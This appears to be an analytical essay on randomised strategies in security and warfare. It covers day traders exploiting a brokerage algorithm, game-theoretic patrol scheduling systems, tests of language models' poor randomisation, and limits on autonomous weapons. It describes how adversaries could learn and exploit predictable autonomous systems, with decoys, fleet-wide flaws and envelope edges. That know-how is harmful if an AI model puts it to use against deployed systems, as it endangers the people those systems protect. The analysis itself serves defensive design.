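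### The traders who moved Timber Hill's prices

The Norwegian traders exploited the system by watching its public orders and trading with it, without a copy of it or a simulator. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* names them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. They did not know each other, and each found the weakness independently.

The system belonged to the brokerage Timber Hill. It offered to buy and sell shares all day, and earned the difference between its buying price and its higher selling price. According to the judgment of Norway's Supreme Court (Norges Høyesterett, 2012), the traders noticed that in some rarely traded shares, the system moved both prices after every trade, however few shares had changed hands.

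Suppose it buys at 100 kroner and sells at 101, and raises both prices by 1 after each purchase. The numbers are invented, but the method is the one in the judgment:

1. The trader buys 1,000 shares at 101.
2. The trader then buys 10 shares at a time, at 102, 103 and 104. These 30 shares cost 3,090 kroner and push the system's buying price up to 104.
3. The trader sells all 1,030 shares back. The system lowers its prices as it buys, so half go at 104 and half at 103, for 106,605 kroner in total.

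The shares cost 104,090 kroner, so the profit is 2,515 kroner. The traders also did the reverse, selling a large block, pushing the price down with small sales and then buying the shares back. They had to finish within a few minutes, before another trader could disturb the pattern.

According to Information Age, Larsen told a newspaper that anyone could work out how the robot behaved from a handful of trades with it. The charges covered 42 instances by one trader and 30 by the other between November 2007 and March 2008, with gross gains of about 243,000 and 156,000 kroner. The Oslo stock exchange's monitoring system raised several alarms, and on 14 March the exchange briefly halted trading in one of the shares. The exchange examined well over 100 instances, according to *Robotsaken*, a presentation to investment firms (Kjøde, 2010).

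Oslo's district court convicted both men of market manipulation in 2010. It gave them suspended sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated 270,000 kroner in total. An appeal court acquitted them in 2011. The prosecution appealed to the Supreme Court, which upheld the acquittals in May 2012 by three votes to two.

All five judges found that the traders had manipulated the market as the statute defines it, by sending misleading signals about demand and creating artificial prices, as the prosecutor stressed afterwards in *Robotsaken* (Knudsen, 2012). But the majority held, with some doubt, that the law was not meant to punish this conduct, because the traders had acted openly, they were too small to do the market much harm, and expert witnesses considered the practice acceptable. The majority was also uneasy about using criminal law to stop investors from adapting to a pre-programmed pattern,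 since a company might knowingly accept such losses if they cost less than improving its software.

Judge Tønder dissented, rejecting the view that the traders had merely taken advantage of a bad competitor. He argued that a human trader would soon have noticed the losses and stopped, whereas the robot carried on for months because nobody responsible for it had spotted the fault.

Timber Hill made learning unusually easy. It responded at once, its prices were public, and a failed attempt cost the traders only a little money. The market was also quiet enough for them to see that their own trades had moved its prices.

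### One lesson for a whole fleet

Timber Hill's system had the same weakness in all three shares in the case. Identical weapons may also share weaknesses, so an enemy could use what it learns from one against the others. Scharre argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that a software flaw in one autonomous weapon is likely to exist in every identical copy, and that militaries should consider the damage the whole fleet could do if it failed at once. Soldiers also make mistakes, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make exactly the same one.

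Most of Scharre's report concerns weapons that attack the wrong targets, and an enemy could deliberately cause such attacks. He calls exploiting predictable behaviour "behavioral hacking" and warns that adversaries would have strong incentives to use it to turn weapons against the forces that deployed them.

An enemy also learns faster from a fleet than from a single boat. Twelve patrol boats in twelve harbours, each choosing independently from the same odds every night, provide 72 sightings in six nights, while one boat would take about ten weeks. The enemy also sees rare mistakes sooner. If the boats mishandle one encounter in a thousand and each meets ten vessels a day, an enemy watching one boat will wait 100 days on average to see a mistake, but an enemy watching 50 boats will wait two.

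The American Patriot air defence system shows how rare faults can appear when there are many chances for error, although no enemy was exploiting the system in this case. Scharre recounts that Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. With sixty Patriot batteries in the invasion and 41,000 sorties by coalition aircraft, there were potentially millions of chances for error, so even a very unlikely error could be expected to happen.

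An enemy may also accept greater losses to learn how a system behaves when more boats use that system. Losing three of its own boats to discover a trick that opens one harbour may not be worthwhile, but it could be well worth it if the same trick opens 50. This assumes that the defending boats all behave alike. Boats with different sensors, local settings or traffic may respond differently to the same decoy.

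### What makes learning in battle expensive

Sightings in war are often wrong. If a watcher at night mistakes one channel for the other 20% of the time, a boat that goes east on 75% of nights will appear to do so on only 65% (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2). The watcher then needs nearly 30 nights instead of nine to find out which channel the boat prefers. Watching for longer won't correct the 65% figure unless the watcher knows how often it makes mistakes.

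Live attempts can be just as hard to interpret. A raid may fail because the boat ignored the decoy, because the decoy's engine failed or because a sentry looked up. The crew that could explain what went wrong may not come back. The attempt also alerts the navy, which can change the boat's behaviour before the enemy has learned enough to exploit it.

A navy that suspects surveillance can also mislead the watchers. It could send the boat east every night for a month and then, when it expects a raid, keep it in the west. An and colleagues assume that the defender can't do this because it doesn't know when someone is watching. The deception does little harm if no one attacks during that month, but if an enemy does, the boat will be in the wrong place.

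Still, enemies do learn under fire, as the missile crews around Hanoi did in December 1972. Those crews had a head start because North Vietnam had already spent months studying the bombers' habits. An enemy planning to fight a fleet of patrol boats could do most of its watching in peacetime, when a fishing boat near the harbour mouth attracts little attention and a wrong guess does it no harm.

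## When does deliberate randomness protect a defender?

Watching a patrol boat helps an enemy only if the boat's past movements help predict its future ones. The navy can make the boat less predictable by choosing its movements at random, with odds calculated so that even an enemy who knows the odds gains as little as possible. Police at Los Angeles International Airport began scheduling checkpoints this way in 2007, and US air marshals and the US Coast Guard followed. But randomness can be worse than a fixed plan if the odds are wrong or the enemy finds out each day's choice in advance.

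### One guard and two gates

Suppose one guard has to protect two gates. An attacker does 3 points of damage by getting through the first gate, 1 by getting through the second, and none if he meets the guard. The game is zero-sum, meaning the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

If the guard always stands at the first gate, the attacker goes to the second and the defender loses 1. If the guard instead stands at the first gate with probability *c* each day and at the second otherwise, the attacker expects to gain 3(1 − *c*) at the first gate and *c* at the second, and will choose the larger. Raising *c* lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the defender does best where they are equal, at *c* = 3/4. The attacker then gains 0.75 on average at either gate, so the defender's expected loss falls from 1 to 0.75.

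| Defender's plan | Expected loss if the attacker knows only the odds | Expected loss if the attacker sees each day's draw |
|---|---|---|
| Always guard the first gate | 1 | 1 |
| Guard each gate half the time | 1.5 | 2 |
| Guard the first gate with probability 3/4 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Tossing a coin between the gates is worse than not randomising at all, because it leaves the valuable gate open half the time.

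Game theorists call the 3/4 plan a minimax strategy because it minimises the maximum expected loss an opponent can inflict. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that in any finite zero-sum game between two players, a player who uses such a strategy loses nothing by announcing its probabilities in advance. Here, an attacker who knew the defender's probabilities would still expect to gain 0.75.

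The draw has to stay secret. An attacker who can see where the guard is before choosing a gate gains 1 on three days out of four and 3 on the other, which averages 1.5. Guarding the first gate every day loses only 1. If the attacker discovers the draw on a share *q* of days and otherwise knows only the odds, the expected loss is 0.75(1 − *q*) + 1.5*q*, which exceeds 1 once *q* is above a third. A defender who expects leaks more often than that would lose less by guarding the first gate every day. The draw can leak through a lookout, a talkative guard or a stolen random seed, and the seed would reveal every future draw the software makes.

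### The general model

A Stackelberg security game extends this reasoning to many targets, and to attackers whose gains do not match the defender's losses. In the version in *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020), a defender has *k* guards for a larger number of targets and chooses a coverage probability *c*ᵢ between 0 and 1 for each target *i*. These probabilities add up to no more than *k*.

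Each target has four payoffs. If the attacker strikes it while a guard is there, the attacker receives *a*ᵢ and the defender *d*ᵢ. If no guard is there, they receive *A*ᵢ and *D*ᵢ. The attacker learns the probabilities, but not the draw, and makes a best response by striking the target with the highest value of

*c*ᵢ*a*ᵢ + (1 − *c*ᵢ)*A*ᵢ.

The defender then expects a payoff of *c*ᵢ*d*ᵢ + (1 − *c*ᵢ)*D*ᵢ at that target. The defender chooses the coverage that maximizes this payoff, knowing that the attacker will respond to that coverage. If several targets attract the attacker equally, the usual assumption is that the attacker picks the one the defender would prefer. The defender can often induce this choice by adjusting the coverage very slightly.

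*Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) gives an example of a target's payoffs. The attacker gains 30 if the target is unguarded and loses 10 if it is guarded, so if the target is guarded with probability *c*, an attack is worth 30 − 40*c* on average. This is negative when *c* is above 75%, and an attacker who can choose not to attack will then stay away. The defender can therefore deter this attack without guarding the target all the time.

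In the zero-sum case with one guard, the optimal schedule can be worked out by hand. The guard's time should reduce the attacker's expected gain to the same level *L* at every target that gets any cover. If such a target is worth *v*ᵢ when unguarded, the guard should spend a share *c*ᵢ = 1 − *L*/*v*ᵢ of the time there. For the two gates, (1 − *L*/3) + (1 − *L*) = 1, which again gives *L* = 0.75. If there were a third gate worth 0.5, the guard should never go there, even though leaving it open could look negligent, because the attacker would still expect to gain less there than at the other two.

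In a zero-sum game, the minimax strategy gives the defender the same guarantee whether or not the attacker has had time to learn the odds, so the defender's best choice stays the same. In other games it can change. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) gives an example in which the best strategy to commit to when the attacker can observe it is not part of any equilibrium when neither side sees the other's strategy before choosing.

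### ARMOR, IRIS, PROTECT and PAWS

A research group led by Milind Tambe, then at the University of Southern California, built the best-known systems that use these games.

| System | User | What it plans | First used | Status reported in January 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Los Angeles airport police | Road checkpoints and dog patrols | 2007 | Police had kept using it for ten years |
| IRIS | US Federal Air Marshal Service | Which flights carry marshals | 2009 | Still in use |
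| PROTECT | US Coast Guard | Harbour patrols and ferry escorts | 2011 | Deployed in Boston, New York and Houston |
| PAWS | Wildlife rangers | Patrols against poaching | Field tests from the mid-2010s | Developers were adding it to widely used park software |

The last column comes from Perrault and colleagues. Their account is almost seven years old, so we can't tell from it which agencies still use the systems.

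ARMOR starts with payoffs that airport security experts helped to estimate, based partly on the number of people in each terminal at different times of day. It can allow for several types of attacker, such as a well-organised group and an amateur, with a probability for each. It calculates the best probabilities for the possible schedules, then draws one at random and gives it to officers as a spreadsheet. Officers can forbid or require particular checkpoints, and the software warns them if this would produce a very unlikely schedule.

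*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that before ARMOR, a checkpoint stayed in one place all day. An attacker who saw it in the morning knew where it would be in the afternoon. ARMOR moves checkpoints during the day, so information about their current randomly chosen locations goes out of date sooner. The police did not hide the system, which appeared on local television and in *Newsweek*.

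IRIS has a harder scheduling problem because marshals have to travel in round trips. The probabilities it assigns to individual flights must be ones that some mix of possible journeys can produce. PROTECT also plans what a crew does in each area. A longer inspection is more likely to catch an attacker than a quick pass, so coverage in its model depends on both how often a boat visits and what the crew does there.

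PAWS has more data because poachers strike far more often than terrorists. It uses ranger records to predict which square kilometres are likely to contain snares, and a game-theoretic model then plans patrols. Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (November 2020) reported that the risk maps would go into the next version of SMART, software that hundreds of parks use, but that the feature for recommending patrols wasn't ready. An undated SMART page describes a later field test in Belize, the first in Latin America.

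Perrault and colleagues also describe how a conservation drone can bluff. The drone can flash a light to warn poachers that a ranger may be coming. In the best plan, it always flashes when a ranger is nearby and sometimes flashes when none is. Suppose rangers are nearby 20% of the time, and a poacher who stays gains 1 if no ranger comes and loses 2 if one does. If the drone always flashed, the light would carry no information and the poacher would stay. If it flashes slightly less than half the time when no ranger is near, the chance that a flash means a ranger is nearby rises above one in three, and the poacher leaves. The drone then drives poachers away almost 60% of the time. The researchers tested their version only in simulation and assumed that the drone never misses a poacher.

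### What the evaluations measured

The most impressive results came from simulations. Jain and colleagues compared ARMOR's dog patrols with a uniform schedule, which sent dogs to each terminal equally often. Across four simulated games based on airport data, the defender averaged −1.47 with six dog teams on the uniform schedule. With ARMOR's schedules, the defender averaged 1.11 with only three teams and 4.41 with six. The researchers also tested air marshal schedules, using a week of real flight data and invented payoffs. In the largest test, with 2,571 flights, a uniform schedule did 19% worse than the calculated one.

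ARMOR was almost certain to do better in this comparison because the simulated attackers optimised the same payoffs that the software had used to plan against them. The result therefore shows how much the right probabilities help a defender if the model is correct.

Laboratory experiments relaxed one of those assumptions by using human attackers who chose their own targets. Taylor and colleagues report that paid volunteers played a game in which they tried to steal gold from pirates, whose defences represented the airport's. ARMOR's method beat uniform schedules in every condition, whether the volunteers knew nothing about the defence or knew its odds exactly. Terrorists might choose targets differently from these volunteers, however.

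Security experts also judged the systems favourably. Outside specialists from Israel concluded that ARMOR was a key part of the airport's defences. The Coast Guard formed a team to think like al-Qaeda-linked attackers, and the team judged that deterrence in Boston had improved after the Coast Guard began using PROTECT there (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012, *PROTECT*). These are informed opinions about what an attacker would think, so they don't measure how many attacks were prevented.

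Records from actual operations are harder to interpret. At Los Angeles, checkpoints detected 4 drug offences in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 during 2008. But the police ran one checkpoint a day before ARMOR, and a larger budget let them run several afterwards. Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* (2008) also reports that ARMOR took away much of the officers' discretion over which cars to search, so they began searching more airport employees. Any of these changes could have increased the number of offences found.

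In Boston, the Coast Guard had no documented reports of illicit activity before PROTECT and received some afterwards, without using more boats. The team of mock attackers had also given crews better guidance on how to patrol, and An and colleagues credit the two changes together. A rise in detections is also an ambiguous sign of success, because a patrol that deters offenders should eventually find fewer of them.

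The Boston data show that patrols became less regular. Before PROTECT, they were concentrated on one day of the week and scarce on another, and on some days crews visited valuable targets less often than minor ones. Afterwards, the weekly pattern disappeared and crews consistently visited valuable targets more often.

Tambe's group ran a controlled field test on the Los Angeles rail system over 21 days in 2013. Patrols that followed game-theoretic schedules caught significantly more fare evaders than ordinary patrols did. The test did not measure deterrence.

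In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) field-tested PAWS's predictions of poaching risk. They chose areas that rangers had seldom patrolled and classified them as high, medium or low risk, without telling the rangers how each area was classified.

| Field test | Share of searched squares with signs of poaching: high risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Uganda, Nov–Dec 2017 | 33% | 24% | 20% |
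| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 47% | 21% | 8% |
| Srepok, Cambodia, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 33% | 13% | 0% |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 32% | 8% | 0% |

The differences were statistically significant in both parks. Rangers in Uganda put more effort into the high-risk squares even without knowing the labels, which may explain part of the difference there. In the first Cambodian test, effort was similar across the groups and the difference was still large. The system can evidently predict where snares are. These tests do not show that random patrols deter poachers, and the 30% improvement that Xu and colleagues report from better patrol planning was calculated rather than measured in the field.

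Deterrence is hard to measure because nobody can count the attacks that security measures prevented. Taylor and colleagues add that switching an airport's defences on and off to compare results would be impractical and possibly unethical. Researchers can run such experiments on more common offences, and the best evidence comes from one on drunk driving in India.

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial in Rajasthan. Some police stations held all their breath-test checkpoints at the best location, while others rotated them among three locations. The rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and night-time deaths by 25%, while the fixed ones had no significant effect. According to J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, holding checkpoints more often increased the effect of the rotating checkpoints but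 not of the fixed ones.

Drivers had learned where the fixed checkpoints were and adapted. According to the trial's registry entry, *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee 2017), the best plan would put half the checks on roads with less offending beforehand, for much the same reason that the guard should sometimes stand at the less valuable gate. In its *Neighborhood* entry, the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy rates the trial "very rigorous" but its results mixed.

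The police in Rajasthan moved their checkpoints without calculating a minimax strategy, so the trial is better evidence for unpredictability in general than for these particular algorithms. Drunk drivers are also easier to deter than a committed attacker, who can prepare for months and may accept being caught.

### Wrong values and careless attackers

The odds depend on estimates, which can be wrong. Suppose the defender believes the first gate is worth 3 and guards it three days in four, but it is really worth 5. An attacker who strikes it gains 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 on average, so the defender would have done better with the fixed plan. The same is true whenever the first gate is really worth more than 4.

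Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the payoffs can change the optimal schedule arbitrarily. In one test, they quadrupled the defender's loss from every successful attack on the airport. The strategy stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. This is only mildly reassuring because the test left the targets' relative importance to the defender unchanged, and the dangerous mistakes are those about relative importance.

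A defender who is unsure about a value can plan for the worst case. If the first gate is worth between 3 and 5, guarding it five days in six limits the expected loss to 0.83 across that range. If the true value is 3, the expected loss is slightly higher than under the ideal plan, but still lower than if the defender always guarded the first gate.

Real attackers may also fail to choose the best target. As in rock-paper-scissors, this can't hurt a defender who uses the minimax strategy in a zero-sum game, but the defender misses a chance to exploit the mistake. If an attacker picked a gate by tossing a coin, a defender who always guarded the first gate would lose only 0.5 on average, compared with 0.75 under the minimax plan. Outside zero-sum games, an attacker's mistake can hurt the defender, because the attacker might choose a target that gains them little but does the defender great harm.

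PROTECT allows for such mistakes with a quantal response model, in which the attacker is more likely to choose better targets but does not always choose the best. If target *i* is worth *u*ᵢ to the attacker on average, the probability of an attack on it is proportional to e^(λ*u*ᵢ). When λ is 0, the attacker chooses completely at random, and as λ grows, the attacker comes closer to always choosing the best target. An and colleagues considered values between 0.5 and 4 plausible and chose 1.5. At 1.5, a target worth one point more than another is about 4.5 times as likely to be attacked.

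In simulations, this plan protected Boston better than one designed for a perfectly rational attacker across the whole plausible range of λ. It also did better when crews' actual coverage of each target differed from the plan by up to 10 or 20 percentage points. But the choice of λ is based on expert opinion about terrorists, and An and colleagues call it a complex issue that needs more work.

### Schedules that people cannot follow

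Crews often depart from their schedules. On the Los Angeles rail system, patrols kept falling behind because a train ran late or a passenger needed medical help, which made the rest of the schedule useless. The researchers replaced it with a plan that gave officers a new instruction for whatever situation they were in, and used this version in the 21-day trial. Mongabay reports that rangers in Cambodia also rarely stayed on a single path, because they followed clues such as trampled grass. Requiring them to walk an exact route would have made them worse at finding poachers.

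Staff also dislike detailed orders. Los Angeles police objected to early schedules that micromanaged the dog patrols and preferred versions with some flexibility. Coast Guard crews had the same complaint about the first design for PROTECT, which sent boats from one target to the next. The researchers then grouped nearby targets into nine patrol areas and gave crews more freedom within each.

This made the schedules practical but gave some of the decisions back to people. If software randomly sends a crew to the north side of the harbour, but the crew always visits the fuel dock first, an attacker can still exploit that habit. Detailed orders would meet no objection on an uncrewed boat, which would also follow the random schedule more closely than a crew, though it would still have to respond to a collision risk or a call for help.

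### How badly people randomise

People who try to be unpredictable tend to avoid repeating themselves. The Los Angeles police used to draw up checkpoint schedules by hand, following a cycle with some random changes. Jain and colleagues found that in these schedules, no checkpoint appeared in the same place two days in a row.

Suppose police have one checkpoint to place on one of five roads. If they choose a road at random each day, each road is unguarded 80% of the time. But if they never use the same road two days in a row, yesterday's road is certain to be unguarded today. In simulations, an attacker who looked for simple patterns did better against the old kind of schedule than against ARMOR's randomized one.

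People also find real randomness suspicious. Coast Guard staff asked whether PROTECT was broken because no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in a 60-day test. If each day's patrol is equally likely to start at any of 24 hours, then on average about two hours will have no patrol starts in 60 days. An officer who changed the schedule to cover every hour evenly would make it easier to predict.

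Laboratory studies support this. According to the summary in *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026), in games that call for a mixed strategy, the average across many players is often close to the equilibrium while individual players depart from it. Practice and high stakes seem to help, since professional tennis players choosing where to serve and footballers taking penalties come closer to the ideal mix.

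### Can language models play mixed strategies?

A language model produces text by drawing each word or word fragment from a probability distribution, so it might seem well suited to random choices. Foster tested six models on matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The models played both roles, in different runs.

In the version with the largest imbalance, the matcher wins $80 if both players choose the first option, $20 if both choose the second, and $10 otherwise. The mismatcher's prizes are the same for both options, so the matcher can avoid being exploited only by choosing each option half the time. The $80 prize makes the first option tempting, though, and when the models could reason before answering, they chose it in 95% to 99.7% of games. In an earlier experiment, people chose it 96% of the time.

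The models' reasoning often included the relevant theory. Foster read a sample of it and found that some models worked out the equilibrium correctly but then argued for a single answer. One wrote that it should in effect be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose the option with the big prize.

When both options had the same payoff, the models nearly always chose whichever one the prompt listed first. Each option was chosen 50% of the time on average only because Foster had varied the order. An opponent who knew the prompt could have predicted almost every move.

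In another task, Foster removed the opponent and told the models what odds to use. When the odds were unequal, such as one in three, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the more likely option every time, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. *Failure to Mix* (2025) had already reported that models struggle to answer with the probabilities a user asks for.

Showing the models their own earlier choices made them behave rather like the Los Angeles schedulers. When the two options were meant to be equally likely, five of the six models switched options between consecutive decisions 80% to 99% of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each option, whereas ten flips of a fair coin split evenly only about a quarter of the time.

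Training may be part of what makes models predictable. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) tested models on rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against an opponent that could query them. As the title indicates, the base models were better at randomness than the aligned models, which had been further trained to follow instructions and behave acceptably.

*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) tested models in a game where the best strategy was to choose completely at random. It found that weaker models stayed predictable whatever the prompt, while stronger ones randomised more when told that this was the equilibrium. Against weak opponents, even the strong models stopped randomising and tried to exploit the opponent's patterns. This can improve their results, but it also lets a cunning opponent lure them into a predictable pattern.

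The most effective remedy was a random number generator. When Foster gave the models one, all six followed the prescribed odds closely, and their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. The game was harder because the models had to decide whether to use the generator. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions when the prizes were balanced but only 7% when one was larger, which is when its choices were easiest to exploit. An opponent who knew the models' habits could still gain 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium against four of the six, but Foster detected no gain against Haiku and Luna.

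Foster did not test the largest models, which may behave differently. Still, telling a language model to "be unpredictable" is not enough to make it randomise well. If a navy used one to direct patrol boats, it would be better to have ordinary software calculate the odds and make the random draw, then have the model carry out the result.

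## Can a system have predictable results and unpredictable moves?

The law of war requires people to foresee the effects of an attack, but seldom every move a weapon makes. A navy could therefore set an operating envelope, meaning limits on area, time, types of target and permitted actions, and let the system choose at random among the moves those limits allow. This might meet the legal requirement while keeping the system's moves hard for enemies to predict.

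The navy might forbid the harbour patrol boat to leave the harbour or fire on anything but warships. Within those limits, a random draw would decide which channel the boat patrols and when it turns. The commander would know in advance what the boat might hit, but an enemy on shore would not know where it would be in an hour. How well this works depends on how many useful moves the limits allow and whether the choice among them makes no difference to the results.

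### British and American versions of the idea

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), a former doctrine publication, distinguished automated systems, which follow preset rules, from autonomous ones, which understand a commander's broader intent and choose their own course of action. It stated that the overall activity of an autonomous aircraft "will be predictable", although "individual actions may not be".

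This sentence was part of a definition and came with no method for building or testing such an aircraft. The ministry also believed that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, so it was describing a hypothetical machine. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to Parliament, Watts objected that the definition set a very high and possibly unattainable bar for autonomy. By that standard, many of the air defences that the ICRC counts as autonomous weapons would only be automated.

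The UK Ministry of Defence has since withdrawn the document and replaced it with *UK Air Power* (2022). The replacement uses NATO's definition, in which an autonomous system acts "within defined parameters" but on a "potentially unpredictable course of action". This definition omits the earlier claim that the system's overall activity will be predictable. The ministry also doubted that rational commanders would want weapons with no human involvement, because the weapons' unpredictability could restrict the commanders' own decisions.

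*JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's main policy on AI, repeats the older sentence in a weaker form, in which the overall activity of an autonomous system "may be predictable". The change from "will" to "may" is sensible because the policy also covers systems that can alter their own behaviour through machine learning. It means someone has to show, for each system, that its results are predictable.

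The United States applied a similar idea to armies and fleets. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018) calls for the country to be "strategically predictable, but operationally unpredictable." America's strength and its joint actions with allies would show that it was committed to deterring aggression, while enemies would be unsure how its forces would deploy and operate.

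The American strategy resembles the British doctrine less than the wording suggests. The Pentagon wanted enemies to predict the strategic part, since a commitment can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it, but the British definition doesn't require an enemy to predict anything. The American strategy has also changed since. According to HSToday's *Department of War Releases 2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), the version released in January 2026 centres on defending the homeland, deterring China and getting allies to do more.

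In 2021, RAND's *Can the U.S. Military Strengthen Deterrence by Becoming More Operationally Unpredictable?* examined how the armed forces might follow the 2018 instruction. RAND pointed out that an enemy will be uncertain how US forces would fight only if it believes they have several ways to achieve their aim. Irregular deployments looked unpromising to RAND, partly because Russia and China could probably see large movements coming. RAND saw more value in developing additional ways of fighting and demonstrating them openly, though this might be costly.

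For a single vehicle, too, choosing at random helps only if it has several workable moves, and each new limit may remove one.

### What a limit costs

Suppose an uncrewed supply vehicle can take any of three routes to an outpost, and an enemy with one ambush party has to pick a route before the vehicle leaves. If the vehicle chooses its route at random, with equal odds for each, it has a one in three chance of meeting the ambush, whichever route the enemy picks.

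Suppose the third route passes a hospital. A fight there could kill patients, so the commander bars it. The vehicle is equally likely to take either of the other two routes, and an enemy who knows the rule ignores the hospital road. The vehicle now meets the ambush half the time.

The same calculation works for other systems. Let *A* be all the moves a system could make, and *S* the moves whose effects meet the legal and safety limits. If the system makes move *a* while the enemy makes move *b*, the defender loses ℓ(*a*, *b*). If the system uses the minimax strategy over the moves in *S*, making each move *a* with probability π(*a*), its expected loss is at most

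*V*(*S*) = min over π of [max over *b* of Σ π(*a*) ℓ(*a*, *b*)].

The limits then raise the defender's expected loss by *V*(*S*) − *V*(*A*). This difference is never negative, because a system that may use every move in *A* can also use any mix of the moves in *S*. If an ambush counts as a loss of 1 and a safe trip as 0, the hospital rule raises the expected loss by 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, or about 17 more ambushes in every 100 trips.

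A tester could easily miss the extra ambushes that result from limiting the vehicle's routes. A vehicle that chooses evenly between the two permitted routes is doing as well as the limits allow, so the tester will find no weakness by comparing it with the best permitted strategy. The extra ambushes appear only in a comparison with the best strategy that ignores the limits.

How much a limit raises the risk of ambush depends heavily on how many options there were to begin with. Barring one of *n* equally good routes raises the ambush rate by 1/(*n* − 1) − 1/*n*. With ten routes, the increase is only about one percentage point, and barring a route that the best mix never used doesn't raise the rate at all. Limits therefore add little risk in open sea but a lot in a town with two bridges. Unfortunately, towns also need the most limits, because most of the civilians are there.

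Some limits restrict how often a system can make a move without forbidding it. Gittis, Vin and Fremont (2022) developed algorithms for problems of this kind in *Randomized Synthesis for Diversity and Cost Constraints with Control Improvisation*. In their example, a designer wants to know how much longer a robot's patrols must be on average to make its route varied enough.

Suppose the supply vehicle's two permitted routes take 10 minutes each, and a detour that avoids the hospital takes 16.

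| Average journey the commander will accept | Share of trips by the detour | Ambush rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 11 minutes | 1/6 | 42% |
| 12 minutes | 1/3 | 33% |

Each extra minute reduces the ambush rate by about 8 percentage points until the vehicle uses all three routes equally. After that, more time on the detour would only make it a better place for an ambush.

### Randomising while an opponent acts

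The supply vehicle chooses its route once, before it drives, but a patrolling drone has to keep choosing moves while others react to it. A move that is safe now may leave the drone with no safe move later.

*Reactive Control Improvisation* (Fremont and Seshia, 2018) presents a way to build controllers for this situation. The designer sets three requirements. The hard constraint must hold every time, whatever the opponent does. The soft constraint must hold with at least a chosen probability. The randomness constraint limits the probability of any one complete sequence of moves. If the limit is 20%, for example, the system must always have at least five acceptable sequences.

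In their example, a surveillance drone on a seven-by-seven grid had to visit four locations within 30 moves without colliding with another drone. At least three-quarters of the time, it also had to avoid visiting any of the four twice. The algorithm found the most random controller that met these requirements. With that controller, no sequence of moves had a probability above about 2 in a trillion. The researchers then flew some of the routes in a drone simulator.

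That tiny figure limits an enemy's chance of guessing the whole sequence, but an attacker needs to know only one place where the drone will turn up. The drone has to visit all four locations, so an enemy who waited at any one of them would eventually meet it. The other drone couldn't wait there because Fremont and Seshia assumed that it could not enter those squares. A designer worried about such an ambush could use the method of Gittis and colleagues, which can require variety in a chosen feature of the route, such as the time of arrival at a particular location.

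### Moves that change the results

So far, every permitted move has had acceptable effects, but a move's effects can change with the time of day. Suppose the vehicle's second route passes a school, and the commander bars it for the half-hour when children arrive. The hospital road is also barred, so only the first route is left, and an enemy who knows the school's hours can ambush the vehicle there whenever it travels during that half-hour.

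If a tenth of the trips fall in that half-hour, an enemy who ambushes every trip succeeds 55% of the time, only slightly more than 50%. But an enemy who needs to stop just one delivery can do better by waiting for the school run. The added risk from the limits therefore has to be measured at the worst moment an enemy could choose. In this case the commander can stop sending the vehicle at that time, but a patrol boat has to keep guarding a harbour even when the ferries are busy.

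An enemy might also create such moments by moving civilians onto the routes it wants to close. Article 51(7) of Additional Protocol I forbids using civilians to impede military operations, but a commander can't rely on every enemy to obey it.

Groups of systems cause a different problem, because their moves can combine to cause harm that no single move would. Suppose three drones each choose one of three fuel depots to strike, independently and with equal odds. One warhead would destroy a depot without harming anyone nearby, but a second on the same depot would spread the fire to neighbouring houses. Of the 27 possible combinations, only six send the drones to three different depots. In the other 21, or 78%, at least two drones hit the same depot, although each has followed its own rules.

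The designer can fix this by setting the limit for the group and drawing one of the six safe combinations at random. Each drone is still equally likely to go to any depot, but an enemy who sees where two of the drones are heading can work out where the third will go. The drones also need either a radio link, which an enemy could jam, or a plan shared before take-off, which an enemy could recover from a crashed drone.

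### Steering a system inside its limits

The patrol boat breaks no rule when it follows a decoy east, because it stays in the harbour and fires at nothing. Its limits keep it from harming civilians but don't ensure that it remains useful.

Fremont and Seshia measure how much freedom an opponent can take away from a system. They define the "width" of a set of acceptable sequences as the number of those sequences the system can keep available against the most restrictive opponent. Their example is a counter that has to stay between −2 and 2, which could equally represent a boat's position in a channel five lanes wide.

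The boat starts in the middle lane. It may stay there or move one lane to either side. The enemy then shifts it by up to one lane, perhaps by crowding it or luring it with a decoy. Both sides then take a second turn. The boat must never leave the channel.

With three choices on each of two turns, the boat has nine possible pairs of moves. To be certain of staying in the channel, it can't end its second move in an outer lane, because the enemy might then push it out. This leaves seven pairs if the enemy never pushes. An enemy who always pushes toward the nearer edge leaves only four, so the width is four and at least one pair must have a probability of 25% or more. If the boat must also finish in the middle lane or to the right of it, the enemy can limit it to one pair.

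An enemy can also exploit the edge of an envelope. If the boat has to turn back at the harbour mouth, raiders can wait just outside. The simulated fighter similarly learned to take advantage of its opponent's minimum height.

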